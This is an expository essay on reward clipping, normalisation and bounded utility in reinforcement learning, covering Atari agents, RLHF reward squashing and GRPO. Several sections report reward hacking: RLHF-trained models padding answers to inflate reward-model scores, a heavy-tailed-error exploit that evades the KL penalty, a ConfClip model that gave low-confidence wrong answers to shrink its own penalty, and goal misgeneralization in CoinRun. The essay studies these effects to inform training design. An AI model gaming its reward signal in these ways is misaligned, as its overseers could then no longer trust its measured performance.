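This limit does not bound the agent's utility. The agent undoes the shift and the scaling whenever it uses a prediction, so a return of 2,000 still counts twice as much as a return of 1,000. Subtracting μ does not give the agent a reason to prolong or end an episode, whereas subtracting a constant from every reward would. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that, with ordinary gradient descent, Pop-Art gives exactly the same predictions as an algorithm that does not change the targets and divides the updates to the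 lower layers by σ², so it changes how fast the layers learn without changing the objective.

Step 3 matters in practice. In one test, a network learned to output numbers up to 1,023, but every thousandth example had a target of 65,535. With normalization but without step 3, the network learned quickly but made large errors on the ordinary numbers after each outlier, which the full method avoided.

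On Atari, van Hasselt and colleagues measured the typical size of a network's updates in each of 57 games. With neither clipping nor Pop-Art, the sizes varied by a factor of more than a million between games. With clipping they varied by a factor of almost 10,000, and with Pop-Art they mostly fell between 1 and 20. The scores changed a great deal:

| Game | With clipping | With Pop-Art, no clipping | Human |
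|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 5,409 | 49,066 | 12,017 |
| Gopher | 14,841 | 56,218 | 2,413 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,711 | 4,964 | 6,952 |
| Frostbite | 1,683 | 3,470 | 4,335 |
| Time Pilot | 8,339 | 4,870 | 5,229 |
| Video Pinball | 309,942 | 56,287 | 17,668 |
| Star Gunner | 60,142 | 589 | 10,250 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts, while the clipped agent got no more reward for a ghost than for a pellet. But in Star Gunner, the Pop-Art agent did slightly worse than random play. It did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of the 57 games. The median change was close to zero, and the mean improvement was about a third of the gap between random and human play.

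An agent trained on the true points can score fewer of them than one trained on clipped rewards. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and starts the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and earned more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor. At a gamma of 0.99, both agents ignored rewards more than a dozen or so seconds ahead, so the Pop-Art agent gave little weight to what happened after its quick gain, while clipping happened to compensate for the overly short horizon.

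### The transformed Bellman operator

Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, kept the full rewards and squashed the values that the network has to predict. Their squashing function is

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz, with ε = 0.01.

The function turns 100 into about ten, 10,000 into 199 and a million into about 11,000. The small term εz keeps the function from becoming too flat, and for values above 10,000 the term contributes more than the square root.

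The network stores squashed values. To compute a target, the agent unsquashes its estimate for the next state, multiplies it by gamma, adds the reward on the game's own scale, and squashes the total:

target = h(r + γ × h⁻¹(estimate for the next state)).

Rewards are added on the original scale, so ten pellets are still worth 100 points and a ghost 1,600. If the environment is deterministic, the learned values converge to h applied to the true values. Because h is strictly increasing, the action with the highest true value also has the highest learned value.

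This changes when outcomes are random, because the agent squashes each possible total before averaging. For example, an agent might choose between a certain 100 points and an even chance of 0 or 250. The gamble has the higher average, 125 points, but under a plain square root it is worth only ½ × √250, or about 7.9, while the certain option is worth 10. The function h gives 8.67 for the gamble and 10.05 for the certain option, so the agent again takes the certain 100 and treats the gamble as if it were worth about 78 points.

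Cramér recommended the same kind of risk aversion in 1728 when he valued money by its square root, and his function, like h, has no upper limit. Below zero, h curves the other way, so the agent prefers an even chance of losing 0 or 250 to a certain loss of 100. The agent's risk aversion also depends on what other rewards it expects. If it will receive another 10,000 points either way, both options lie on a nearly straight part of the curve, and the agent takes the gamble on gains that it would otherwise refuse.

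Pohlen and colleagues acknowledge that the learned values may differ from h of the true values when the environment is random. They prove that the update is still a contraction if gamma is small enough, but for their function the proof requires gamma below about 0.02, and they used 0.999. Much of this difficulty doesn't show up in Atari games because the console is deterministic by design, as Castro notes. Researchers have to add randomness, for example by starting each game with a random number of idle steps.

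The full system scored above an average human on 40 of 42 games and above an expert player on 34. It also used demonstrations from the expert, and an extra penalty that stopped updates from disturbing the estimates for the next state. Without this penalty, training at a gamma of 0.999 often collapsed, so the squash alone doesn't account for the longer horizon. But in a test on six games, performance was much worse with the ordinary Bellman update, and Pop-Art was also a poor substitute. Pohlen and colleagues suspect that Pop-Art did poorly because the demonstrations contained highly rewarding states from the very start, before its statistics had adapted. *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (de la Cruz, Du and Taylor, 2018) later used the same operator to replace reward clipping in A3C, a different kind of learner.

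### MuZero and DreamerV3

MuZero, the subject of *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns a model of its environment and plans with it. It scored 962 in the Atari game Bank Heist and 1.65 million in Atlantis, so it too had to handle values of very different sizes. *Continuous Control for Searching and Planning with a Learned Model* (2020) reuses and describes MuZero's method. The network squashes each reward and value with Pohlen's function and represents the result as a mixture of the two nearest whole numbers. To read out a prediction, it averages over the whole numbers and then undoes the squash. With the constants above, the planner receives a conservative estimate of 78 for an even chance of 0 or 250, which averages 125.

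DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe, also learns inside its own model. It used one configuration for more than 150 tasks and was the first system to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data. Its squashing function, symlog, is stronger than a square root:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1).

Symlog turns a million into 13.8. If a network learned the average of symlog values and then undid the logarithm, an even chance of 0 or 250 would come out as 14.8 instead of the true average of 125.

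Hafner and colleagues avoid this for rewards and returns. Their network assigns probabilities to a fixed grid of values, spaced closely near zero and more widely further out. Its prediction is the probability-weighted average of these values on the original scale, which is 125 for the gamble. Training depends only on the probabilities, so a large return doesn't cause a large update. The logarithm determines the spacing of the grid and doesn't affect how the agent weighs outcomes. The grid ends at about 485 million on either side of zero, which caps the returns the network can represent. DreamerV3 is still a standard point of comparison, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) counts symlog among the choices that keep its training stable.

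DreamerV3 also rescales returns before using them to improve its policy, dividing them by the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns. Using percentiles keeps a few episodes with unusually high returns from shrinking all the other returns. Subtracting a constant would make no difference, because pushing up the probabilities of all actions equally leaves the policy unchanged.

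Dividing every return by the same positive number doesn't change which policy has the highest expected return, but it does change the size of the returns relative to the entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its actions random so that it goes on exploring. This bonus has a fixed weight of 0.0003. In a one-step choice, if the normalized returns of two actions differ by 0.001, the best policy under the combined objective picks the better action 28 times as often as the other. If the rewards were ten times smaller and were not rescaled, it would pick the better action only 1.4 times as often as the other. Rescaling keeps the balance between returns and bonus similar from game to game.

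DreamerV3 does not rescale returns if their range is below 1. When rewards are rare, the range is close to zero, and dividing by it would amplify noise enough to overwhelm the entropy bonus. Hafner and colleagues note that methods that divide by a standard deviation can have this problem.

### Reward scaling in PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), one of the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, adjusts a policy directly and limits how far each update can move it. Sullivan and colleagues explain that implementations usually divide returns by a running standard deviation. At any one moment, this multiplies all returns by the same positive number, so it preserves the ranking of policies. But the standard deviation changes during training. If it doubled mid-episode and the code divided each reward by the current value, later rewards would count half as much as earlier ones.

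Rescaling that is harmless in theory can still determine whether training works. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. Normalizing the value function's targets was crucial for HalfCheetah and Humanoid, helped slightly on two other robots, and significantly hurt performance on the fifth, Walker2d. They were not sure why, but suspected that normalization changes how fast the value function learns.

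Another common step is to normalize advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the policy's average. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that doing this within each small batch made little difference. In *Muesli*, Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021) divided advantages by a running standard deviation and, in one part of the update, clipped the result to between −1 and 1. When they multiplied the advantages by factors from a thousandth to a thousand on two Atari games, performance hardly changed with clipping but fell sharply without it at factors of 100 or more.

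Clipping an advantage is much less drastic than clipping a reward. Muesli clips an estimate that already averages over an action's good and bad outcomes, so clipping can make a worse action tie with a better one but not rank above it. The clip limits the size of the policy step, so the clipped target can differ from the old policy by at most 46% of the total probability. This reasoning does not cover Muesli's value estimates, which use the same squashing function as MuZero's.

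Sullivan and colleagues added DreamerV3's techniques to PPO to see whether they help more generally. On Atari without reward clipping, the techniques recovered most of the performance that clipping gives, and symlog had by far the largest effect. They did not improve overall performance on Atari with clipping, or on a set of robot tasks whose returns already lay between 0 and 1,000.

### Clipping as an implementation choice

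Clipping is still in use, and recent work describes its effects more explicitly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists the loss of information about reward magnitude as the drawback of clipping, but describes this loss as often acceptable for learning robust behavior. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* includes reward clipping among 37 implementation details that another team found necessary to reproduce PPO's Atari results.

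Castro treats clipping as a gap between the mathematical problem and the code. Rewards of 1 and 1,000 may come from very different situations in the game, but after clipping the agent receives the same number for both. Castro concludes that clipping makes the rewards only partially observable. On this view, the clipped and unclipped games are different problems, and a paper should specify which one its algorithm solved.

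Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, prove a general limit on the return lost by changing rewards, but it guarantees little for clipping. If each reward changes by at most b, the best policy for the new rewards loses at most 2b/(1 − γ) in return, measured by the original rewards. With γ = 0.99, a change of 0.01 per step limits the loss to 2 points. Clipping a 1,600-point reward for a ghost to 1 changes it by 1,599, which raises the limit to almost 320,000 points.

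Clipping can also give a positive total reward to a cycle of actions that should earn zero. Suppose a courier gets 1 for each parcel it loads and −1 for each it unloads without delivering. Loading three parcels one at a time and then unloading them all at once should earn 3 − 3 = 0. If the code clips the −3 to −1, the courier gains 2 each time it repeats the cycle.

*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checked for this kind of exploit in language-model agents that receive rewards for single turns as well as for the finished task. The system clips the turn rewards to keep them comparable in size to the final reward, and its training code also normalizes rewards within groups of runs. The paper measures the effect of clipping but does not claim that clipping preserves the best policy. Across a shopping task, a household task and mathematics problems, clipping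 changed the reward on 0.4% to 5.2% of turns. In 57,600 training runs of the household task, extra credit from clipping made up 1.1% to 1.4% of all positive credit, and on average clipping removed slightly more credit than it added. The agents had not learned to exploit the clipping, although this doesn't prove that a stronger agent couldn't.

### Bounding the learning signal and bounding preferences

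An agent's objective sums rewards over time and averages the totals over possible outcomes. A cap or nonlinear function applied before the summing can change how the agent compares many small rewards with one large reward. Applied before the averaging, it can change how the agent compares gambles. An increasing function applied after both steps doesn't change how policies rank, and neither does multiplying by a positive constant at any stage. This is why Pop-Art can keep every training target within 100 of zero without limiting the range of the agent's utility, while DQN's clipping, which is applied to each reward before the summing, bounds the utility itself.

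The two cases can be distinguished by offering the agent a choice between 1 point for certain and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a prize. An agent that maximizes expected points prefers the gamble if the prize is more than 1,000 points. An agent with clipped rewards refuses the gamble however large the prize is. This is one form of the insensitivity to large numbers that critics of bounded utility object to. The table shows how large the prize must be under each device alone, when both outcomes arrive at the same step.

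| Device | What it acts on | Prize needed | Changes the ranking of policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward clipping (DQN) | Each reward, before adding | No prize is enough | Yes, unless all nonzero rewards have the same size or already lie within the limits |
| Error clipping (DQN) | Each error, before averaging | No prize is enough | Yes, if outcomes vary by much more than 1 |
| Symlog, averaged before undoing the logarithm | Each total, before averaging | About 10³⁰¹ | Only if outcomes are uncertain |
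| Transformed Bellman operator; MuZero's squash with the same constants | Each total, before averaging | About 26,300 | Only if outcomes are uncertain |
| DreamerV3's value grid | How the network represents returns | Just over 1,000 | No, for returns below about 485 million |
| DreamerV3's return scaling | All returns alike | Just over 1,000 | No, but it changes the balance with the entropy bonus |
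| PPO's reward scaling | All returns alike | Just over 1,000 | No, if the scale stays fixed during an episode; it also changes the balance with any entropy bonus |
| Muesli's advantage clipping | Average advantages, after averaging | Just over 1,000 | No, though it can create ties within an update |
| Pop-Art | Training targets, with the outputs converted back | Just over 1,000 | No |

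## Bounded and normalised rewards in training language models

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, each token is an action and the whole response is an episode. The reward for quality usually arrives once, at the end. It can come from a check, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or from a reward model, a second network that learns from people's comparisons which responses they prefer. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses both in one baseline. Mathematics and code responses receive 0 or 1, translations receive the average of a word-overlap measure and a learned score rescaled to between 0 and 1, and dialogue responses receive a reward model's score.

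Responses have a maximum length, so the return is finite without discounting, and the discount factor gamma is usually 1. Gamma doesn't appear at all in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular algorithm for pass/fail rewards, which gives every token in a response the same advantage (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Exploration vs Exploitation*). *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a gamma of 0.999, but its training examples were shorter than 512 tokens. With that gamma, the final reward keeps 60% of its weight over 512 tokens but would keep less than 0.005% over 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

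A reward model may give unpredictable scores to responses that the length limit cuts off. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recommends scoring only responses that finish within the limit and penalising the rest.

### Why an unbounded score invites exploitation

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer response A to response B is σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The score measures confidence and has no upper limit. A response that beats a reference response 99.9% of the time scores 2.3 points more than one that beats it 99% of the time, which is the same gain as going from a 50% chance to a 91% chance. A model in training can therefore keep earning reward long after people would stop noticing any improvement, in a range where the reward model was trained on few useful comparisons.

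Designers usually try to limit this by penalizing the trained model's KL divergence from the starting model. The divergence is the average, over the trained model's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. Training then maximizes the average score minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail completely. They treat the score as true utility plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential function of x. If the error makes the starting model's scores heavy-tailed, some policies have an average score as high as one likes and a divergence as close to zero as one likes. The construction is short:

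1. Pick a high threshold t.
2. Raise the probability of a score above t to c/t, and scale down the other responses evenly to make room.
3. The average score rises by at least about c.
4. The divergence is about c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability rose. With heavy tails this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t rises.

Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, and c is 10. With t = 1,000, the chance of a score above t rises from one in a billion to 1%, at a divergence of about 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, the divergence is only about 0.0003, and the gain in score is at least as large. If the tail were exponential, with a chance of e^(−t), the divergence would be about 10 at both thresholds. In the heavy-tailed case, the trained model behaves like the original at least 99% of the time and exploits an error the rest of the time, so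 its true utility barely changes.

The result is much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility. If true utility also has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises its average without limit.

A cap on the score blocks the exploit. If no response can earn more than 1, producing a flawed response 1% of the time adds at most 0.01 to the average. The cap has to apply to each response, because, as Kwa and colleagues point out, squashing the average score instead makes matters worse. The squashed average soon stops rising, and the model then gains most by moving back towards the starting model while keeping only rare exploits. A language model with a finite context window has finitely many possible inputs, so strictly speaking its scores are bounded already. But a bound far above ordinary scores gives little protection, as with Kosonen's very high cap on the value of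 lives saved.

The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, although one set of scores for random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models scored too highly, but using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13. In earlier experiments, however, optimizing a learned score too hard had lowered true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are not independent in practice, so light tails alone don't make a score safe to optimize.

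They also give a case against capping, which helps when extreme scores are mostly errors but does harm when they are real. A stock trader's profits are heavy-tailed, so an agent trained on clipped profits gets the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Squashing the score

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a squashing function from a definition of the goal. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response, and they want the trained model to write as the starting model would if all its responses were good. By Bayes' rule, that means multiplying each response's original probability by its chance of being good. Training with a KL penalty of weight 1 multiplies the original probability by e^(reward), so the reward should be the logarithm of that chance:

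reward = log σ(score − reference score).

If one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time, training on raw scores multiplies the ratio of the second response's probability to the first's by ten, while training on the transformed scores multiplies it by only 1.01.

The transformation also changes how goals combine. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being helpful and a 90% chance of being harmless, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores have the same total, because the second response's high harmlessness score makes up for its low helpfulness score. The transformed rewards favor the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

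This reward has an upper limit of 0 but no lower limit. A response that matches the reference gets −0.69, and one that scores 20 points below it gets about −20. The upper limit removes the incentive to chase enormous scores, but a small chance of an enormously bad score can still dominate the expected reward.

Fu and colleagues use σ(score − reference score), without the logarithm, and average it over up to ten reference responses. This reward lies between 0 and 1 and equals the reward model's estimate of the chance that the response beats a reference. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO on each of several rewards. Another language model then judged the trained models' responses against the starting model's, with a correction for response length.

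| Reward during training | Limits | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | None | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Score standardized by running mean and standard deviation | None fixed in advance | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | Move with the mean | 0% | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid | Upper limit only | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Score rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 0 to 1 | 67.0% | 1,159 |
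| Sigmoid | 0 to 1 | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The starting model's average length was 899. A win rate of 50% would mean no change. The model trained with the raw score padded its answers and strung together impressive phrases. When asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, one model praised Caribbean beaches at length and gave no prices.

Clipping probably failed because its limits rose with the running mean, so a model could raise them by inflating its scores. Fu and colleagues found that fixed upper limits on the raw score did help. They also found that the reward model's estimate of the probability that a response beats the reference matched the judge's verdicts only up to about 0.8. With a sigmoid reward, the model can gain at most 0.2 above that point.

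Their theoretical argument is weaker than their experiments. They prove that the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)², which is a million at their γ of 0.999, but a reward that arrives once and lies between 0 and 1 already has a variance of at most ¼. The training curves are better evidence, since the network that predicts returns had smaller and steadier errors with the squashed reward.

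The sigmoid did little to improve the best version of the model reached during training. It mainly kept quality high for longer, which makes it easier to stop training at a good point. Qwen3-4B, another open model, didn't collapse even with raw scores.

### When clipping makes little difference

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the clipping range hardly mattered. They train a network to estimate the probability D that a piece of reasoning is sound, and use log D − log(1 − D) as the reward, as Jena and colleagues did in grid worlds. This reward is unbounded in both directions. When it was clipped to ±1, ±3, ±5 and ±10, a small Llama model solved 57%, 54%, 58% and 52% of school mathematics problems, compared with 58% without clipping.

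This is consistent with the results for squashed scores, because Fanconi and colleagues train with GRPO. GRPO standardizes rewards after the clip, which limits the size of the update even without clipping. Fu and colleagues also saw smaller effects with GRPO. On a Llama model, the win rate was about 62% with their sigmoid and 52% with the raw score. On Qwen3-4B, the sigmoid did slightly worse, with 81% against 84%.

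Standardizing is not always enough. *ConfClip* (2025) weights rewards by the model's confidence in its answer. In one test without clipping, the model produced only wrong answers after a few steps. The paper's explanation is that lower confidence reduced the penalty for a wrong answer, so the model could shrink its own penalty and learned to give wrong answers with low confidence.

The choice of statistics used to normalise rewards also matters. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) gives a learned reward to each short segment of a response. Standardising these rewards with a single mean and standard deviation for all segments worked about as badly as not standardising them, so the paper used statistics that vary with a segment's position in the text.

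### Normalizing within a group

GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes each response's advantage as

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

With pass/fail rewards and a group of eight, the advantages depend only on the number of successes.

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
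| 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

For one success in a group of eight, the mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is √(1/8 × 7/8) ≈ 0.33, so the advantage is 0.875/0.33, or √7 ≈ 2.65. Code that divides by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation gives 2.47. In any group of G numbers, none can be more than √(G − 1) standard deviations from the mean, so the advantage is limited whatever the rewards are, as training targets are under Pop-Art.

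Unlike Pop-Art, GRPO never converts its normalised rewards back to the original scale. Suppose four of eight responses take a guaranteed reward of 1 and the other four take a gamble with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million. The gamble is worth 1,000 on average. But in 99.6% of such groups no gamble pays off, so each safe response gets an advantage of 1 and each gamble gets −1. In the remaining groups, a winning gamble gets an advantage of at most 2.65. On average the update therefore favours the safe response, however large the prize. If GRPO subtracted the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the average update would favour the gamble.

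GRPO also inherits PPO's limit on how far an update can move each token's probability. With the common setting of 0.2, an update stops favouring further increases in a token's probability once it has risen by 20%, so a token at 60% can gain 12 percentage points and a token at 1% only 0.2. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) show in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that a limit on increases tends to make a language model's output less varied and a limit on decreases tends to make it more varied, even if the rewards are random.

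### The arcsine objective

Pass/fail rewards have no extreme values to tame, but dividing by the standard deviation still changes what training maximizes. Let p be the model's success rate on a question. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive the new objective for large groups:

1. If each response's weight in the update is its reward, 1 or 0, the average update points along the gradient of p.
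2. As with DreamerV3's returns, subtracting the mean doesn't change the average update.
3. The standard deviation of a reward that is 1 with probability p is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it multiplies the gradient of p by 1/√(p(1 − p)).
4. The function of p with this derivative is 2 arcsin(√p), so training climbs its average over questions instead of the average of p.

The function rises from 0 at p = 0 to π at p = 1 and is steepest at the ends. Raising a success rate from 0 to 1% adds 0.2, ten times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. Small groups weaken this emphasis. In the idealized formula, progress on a question with a 1% success rate counts five times as much as progress at 50%, but with groups of eight it counts only 1.4 times as much. When p is 1%, a group of eight contains no successes 92% of the time, and the update is then zero.

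Other algorithms lead to other functions of p. One form of rejection sampling discards the wrong responses and trains equally on the correct ones, so its objective is close to the logarithm of p. The table compares three models on the same two questions.

| Success rates | Average success rate | Average of 2 arcsin(√p) | Average of ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 70% | 2.03 | −0.40 |
| 100% and 38% | 69% | 2.24 | −0.48 |
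| 68% and 68% | 68% | 1.94 | −0.39 |

Plain policy gradient (REINFORCE) favors the first model, GRPO favors the second, and rejection sampling favors the third. The same is true with groups of eight.

In language model training, capped rewards don't guarantee a bounded objective. If the algorithm samples until it has a fixed number of correct answers, the objective is exactly ln p, where p is the probability of a correct answer, and this has no lower limit. Normalising rewards by their variance instead of their standard deviation gives an objective of roughly ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no limit in either direction.

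Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. The functions all rank models the same way when there is only one question, and a model flexible enough to answer every question perfectly maximizes all of them. The choice matters when a model has to do worse on one question to do better on another, or when training stops early.

### Objections and later variants

Liu and colleagues (2025) criticized the division by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to questions that a model almost always or almost never solves. Their version, Dr. GRPO, only subtracts the mean. They also objected to dividing each response's update by its length, because this makes the penalty per token smaller for a long wrong answer than for a short one. Park and colleagues drop the standard deviation but keep the division by length. Without the division by the standard deviation,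 a lone success in a group of eight has an advantage of 0.875. The advantages are still bounded, but the bound depends on the range of the rewards.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports a more serious fault when outcomes depend on chance. Models trained with GRPO to predict probabilities became extremely overconfident, while models trained with PPO, or with GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, were well calibrated. This can happen when, for example, an event has an 80% chance, half the group predicts 80% and half predicts 100%, and the penalty is the squared error. The 100% prediction is better by 0.04 if the event happens and worse by 0.36 if it doesn't, so the 80% prediction is better by 0.04 on average. Normalization turns both differences into 2, and because the event happens four times in five, the 100% prediction is then better by 1.2 on average.

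The evidence from mathematics training is more favorable to group normalization. In *GPG* (2025), normalizing rewards within each group worked better than normalizing across the whole batch of prompts, even though using one scale for the batch treats all questions alike.

*DCPO* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) keeps the division but also uses statistics from all earlier responses to the same prompt. A group in which every response fails can still contribute to the update if some earlier responses succeeded. On a 2024 competition test, the 7-billion-parameter DCPO model solved 38.8% of problems on average, compared with 32.1% for GRPO. Gains on smaller models were slight. The method also changes the limits on token probabilities, so the new statistics may not explain all of the improvement.

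Normalisation also affects the KL penalty. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), which independently proves the arcsine result, points out that the penalty is divided by the standard deviation if it is included in the reward, but not if it is added afterwards. The division scales up the reward about five times as much at a 1% success rate as at 50%, so a separate penalty restrains the model less on hard questions than on moderately hard ones.

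### A bounded objective without a utility function

With pass/fail rewards, the expected reward is the success rate, which is already bounded. GRPO adds a limit on each advantage and replaces the success rate with a function that lies between 0 and π. But the resulting training objective does not have a bounded utility function in the decision theorist's sense, because it violates the independence condition.

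Suppose one model always solves the first of two questions and solves the second 38% of the time, while another does the reverse. Both have an arcsine objective of 2.24. If a coin flip before each response decides which model answers, the success rate is 69% on both questions and the objective falls to 1.96. Independence requires a coin flip between two equally good options to be as good as either, so the arcsine objective violates it. Expected reward satisfies it, since it is 69% in all three cases.

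## Whether a trained policy inherits the bound on its rewards

AIXI maximizes expected return by definition, so a bound on its return is a bound on its utility. A trained network is not defined as maximizing return. Training uses rewards to adjust the network's weights, and afterwards the network usually runs without receiving any reward. A cap on training rewards bounds the network's preferences only if those preferences match the rewards.

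### Reward as a training signal

Policy-gradient methods use rewards to make actions more or less likely. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that researchers should understand reward through this effect on the network, not as a measure of how good an outcome is. On this view, reward is not a utility function, and a trained agent will probably not value reward above all else.

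In Turner's example, a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to put the trash away, such as recognizing trash and grabbing it. Turner sees no reason to expect the robot to press the button itself if it later learns that it can, because training has strengthened computations about trash and not about the button. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both.

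One objection is that training selects policies that earn a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly care about other things.

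This argument applies to reward caps. Suppose a courier's reward is the number of parcels it delivers in a step, capped at 1, and it never has more than one parcel to deliver during training. The capped and uncapped rewards are equal at every step, so they produce the same network. The cap can't have affected what the courier does when someone offers it 50 parcels at once. To learn whether the network's preferences are bounded, one has to study the network as well as its reward function.

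### When training or planning closes the gap

The cap does affect the network if it often changes the reward during training, as clipping did in Ms. Pac-Man. Some algorithms are guaranteed, in the limit, to learn the values that the capped rewards imply. Q-learning's guarantee requires it to visit every state-action pair infinitely often, including those where the cap applies. Turner accepts such theorems but thinks their conditions don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

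Explicit planning also makes behavior depend more directly on reward. MuZero, for example, chooses actions by searching for those with a high predicted return. Turner limits the essay's claims to methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which learn without a model of the environment, and agrees that AIXI is a reward maximizer. But a network trained by PPO could itself learn to plan, which makes this limit less clear. Language models are also trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning could strengthen concepts of reward they have already learned. Turner's essay leaves the effect of this earlier training open.

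Even a planner such as MuZero relies on learned predictions. If its network predicted reward where there was none, the search would steer the agent there. A cap on the true reward would limit the planner's estimates only where the network had learned the cap or had a limited output range.

### Agents that learned a different goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent can stay competent in a new environment while pursuing something other than its reward. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode, so the return is bounded. They trained the agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they put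 the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level.

PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts returns. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible, and the highest values to positions beside the end wall. But when the researchers made this wall passable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there. Instead of learning to value the coin, the actor had apparently learned to move right and the critic to value the wall, which suggests that one trained agent can contain two different proxies for its reward.

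In another test, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it picked the gem 89% of the time.

A third experiment comes closest to testing a bound. The agent collects keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns reward. Each key opens one chest, so the number of useful keys is capped at the number of chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent never reached this cap. Langosco and colleagues then reversed the ratio, so that half the keys were useless. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the delay lowered its discounted return. It had not learned the limit, which had never mattered in training. However, each maze held only a limited number of keys, so the result doesn't show that the agent's preferences were unbounded.

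More varied training helps an agent learn the intended goal. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to seek it in new places. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that trained with the coin always on the right, kept learning in new levels without any information about reward, and learned to seek the coin. The rewards were therefore compatible with both seeking the coin and moving right, and the learning method determined which goal the agent acquired. By the same reasoning, a designer who wants a policy to respect a cap should include training situations where the cap makes a difference.

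### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Reinforcement learning is only part of a language model's training, so its preferences may come largely from the text it learned from. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure models' preferences directly. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They asked about each pair ten times in each order, because models that are nearly indifferent often choose based on which option comes first.

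They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome x varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose x 84% of the time. The fit finds the means and variances that best match the observed choices. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of choices that Mazeika and colleagues had held back, compared with 50.3% for random answers. More capable models fitted better and had fewer cycles in their preferences.

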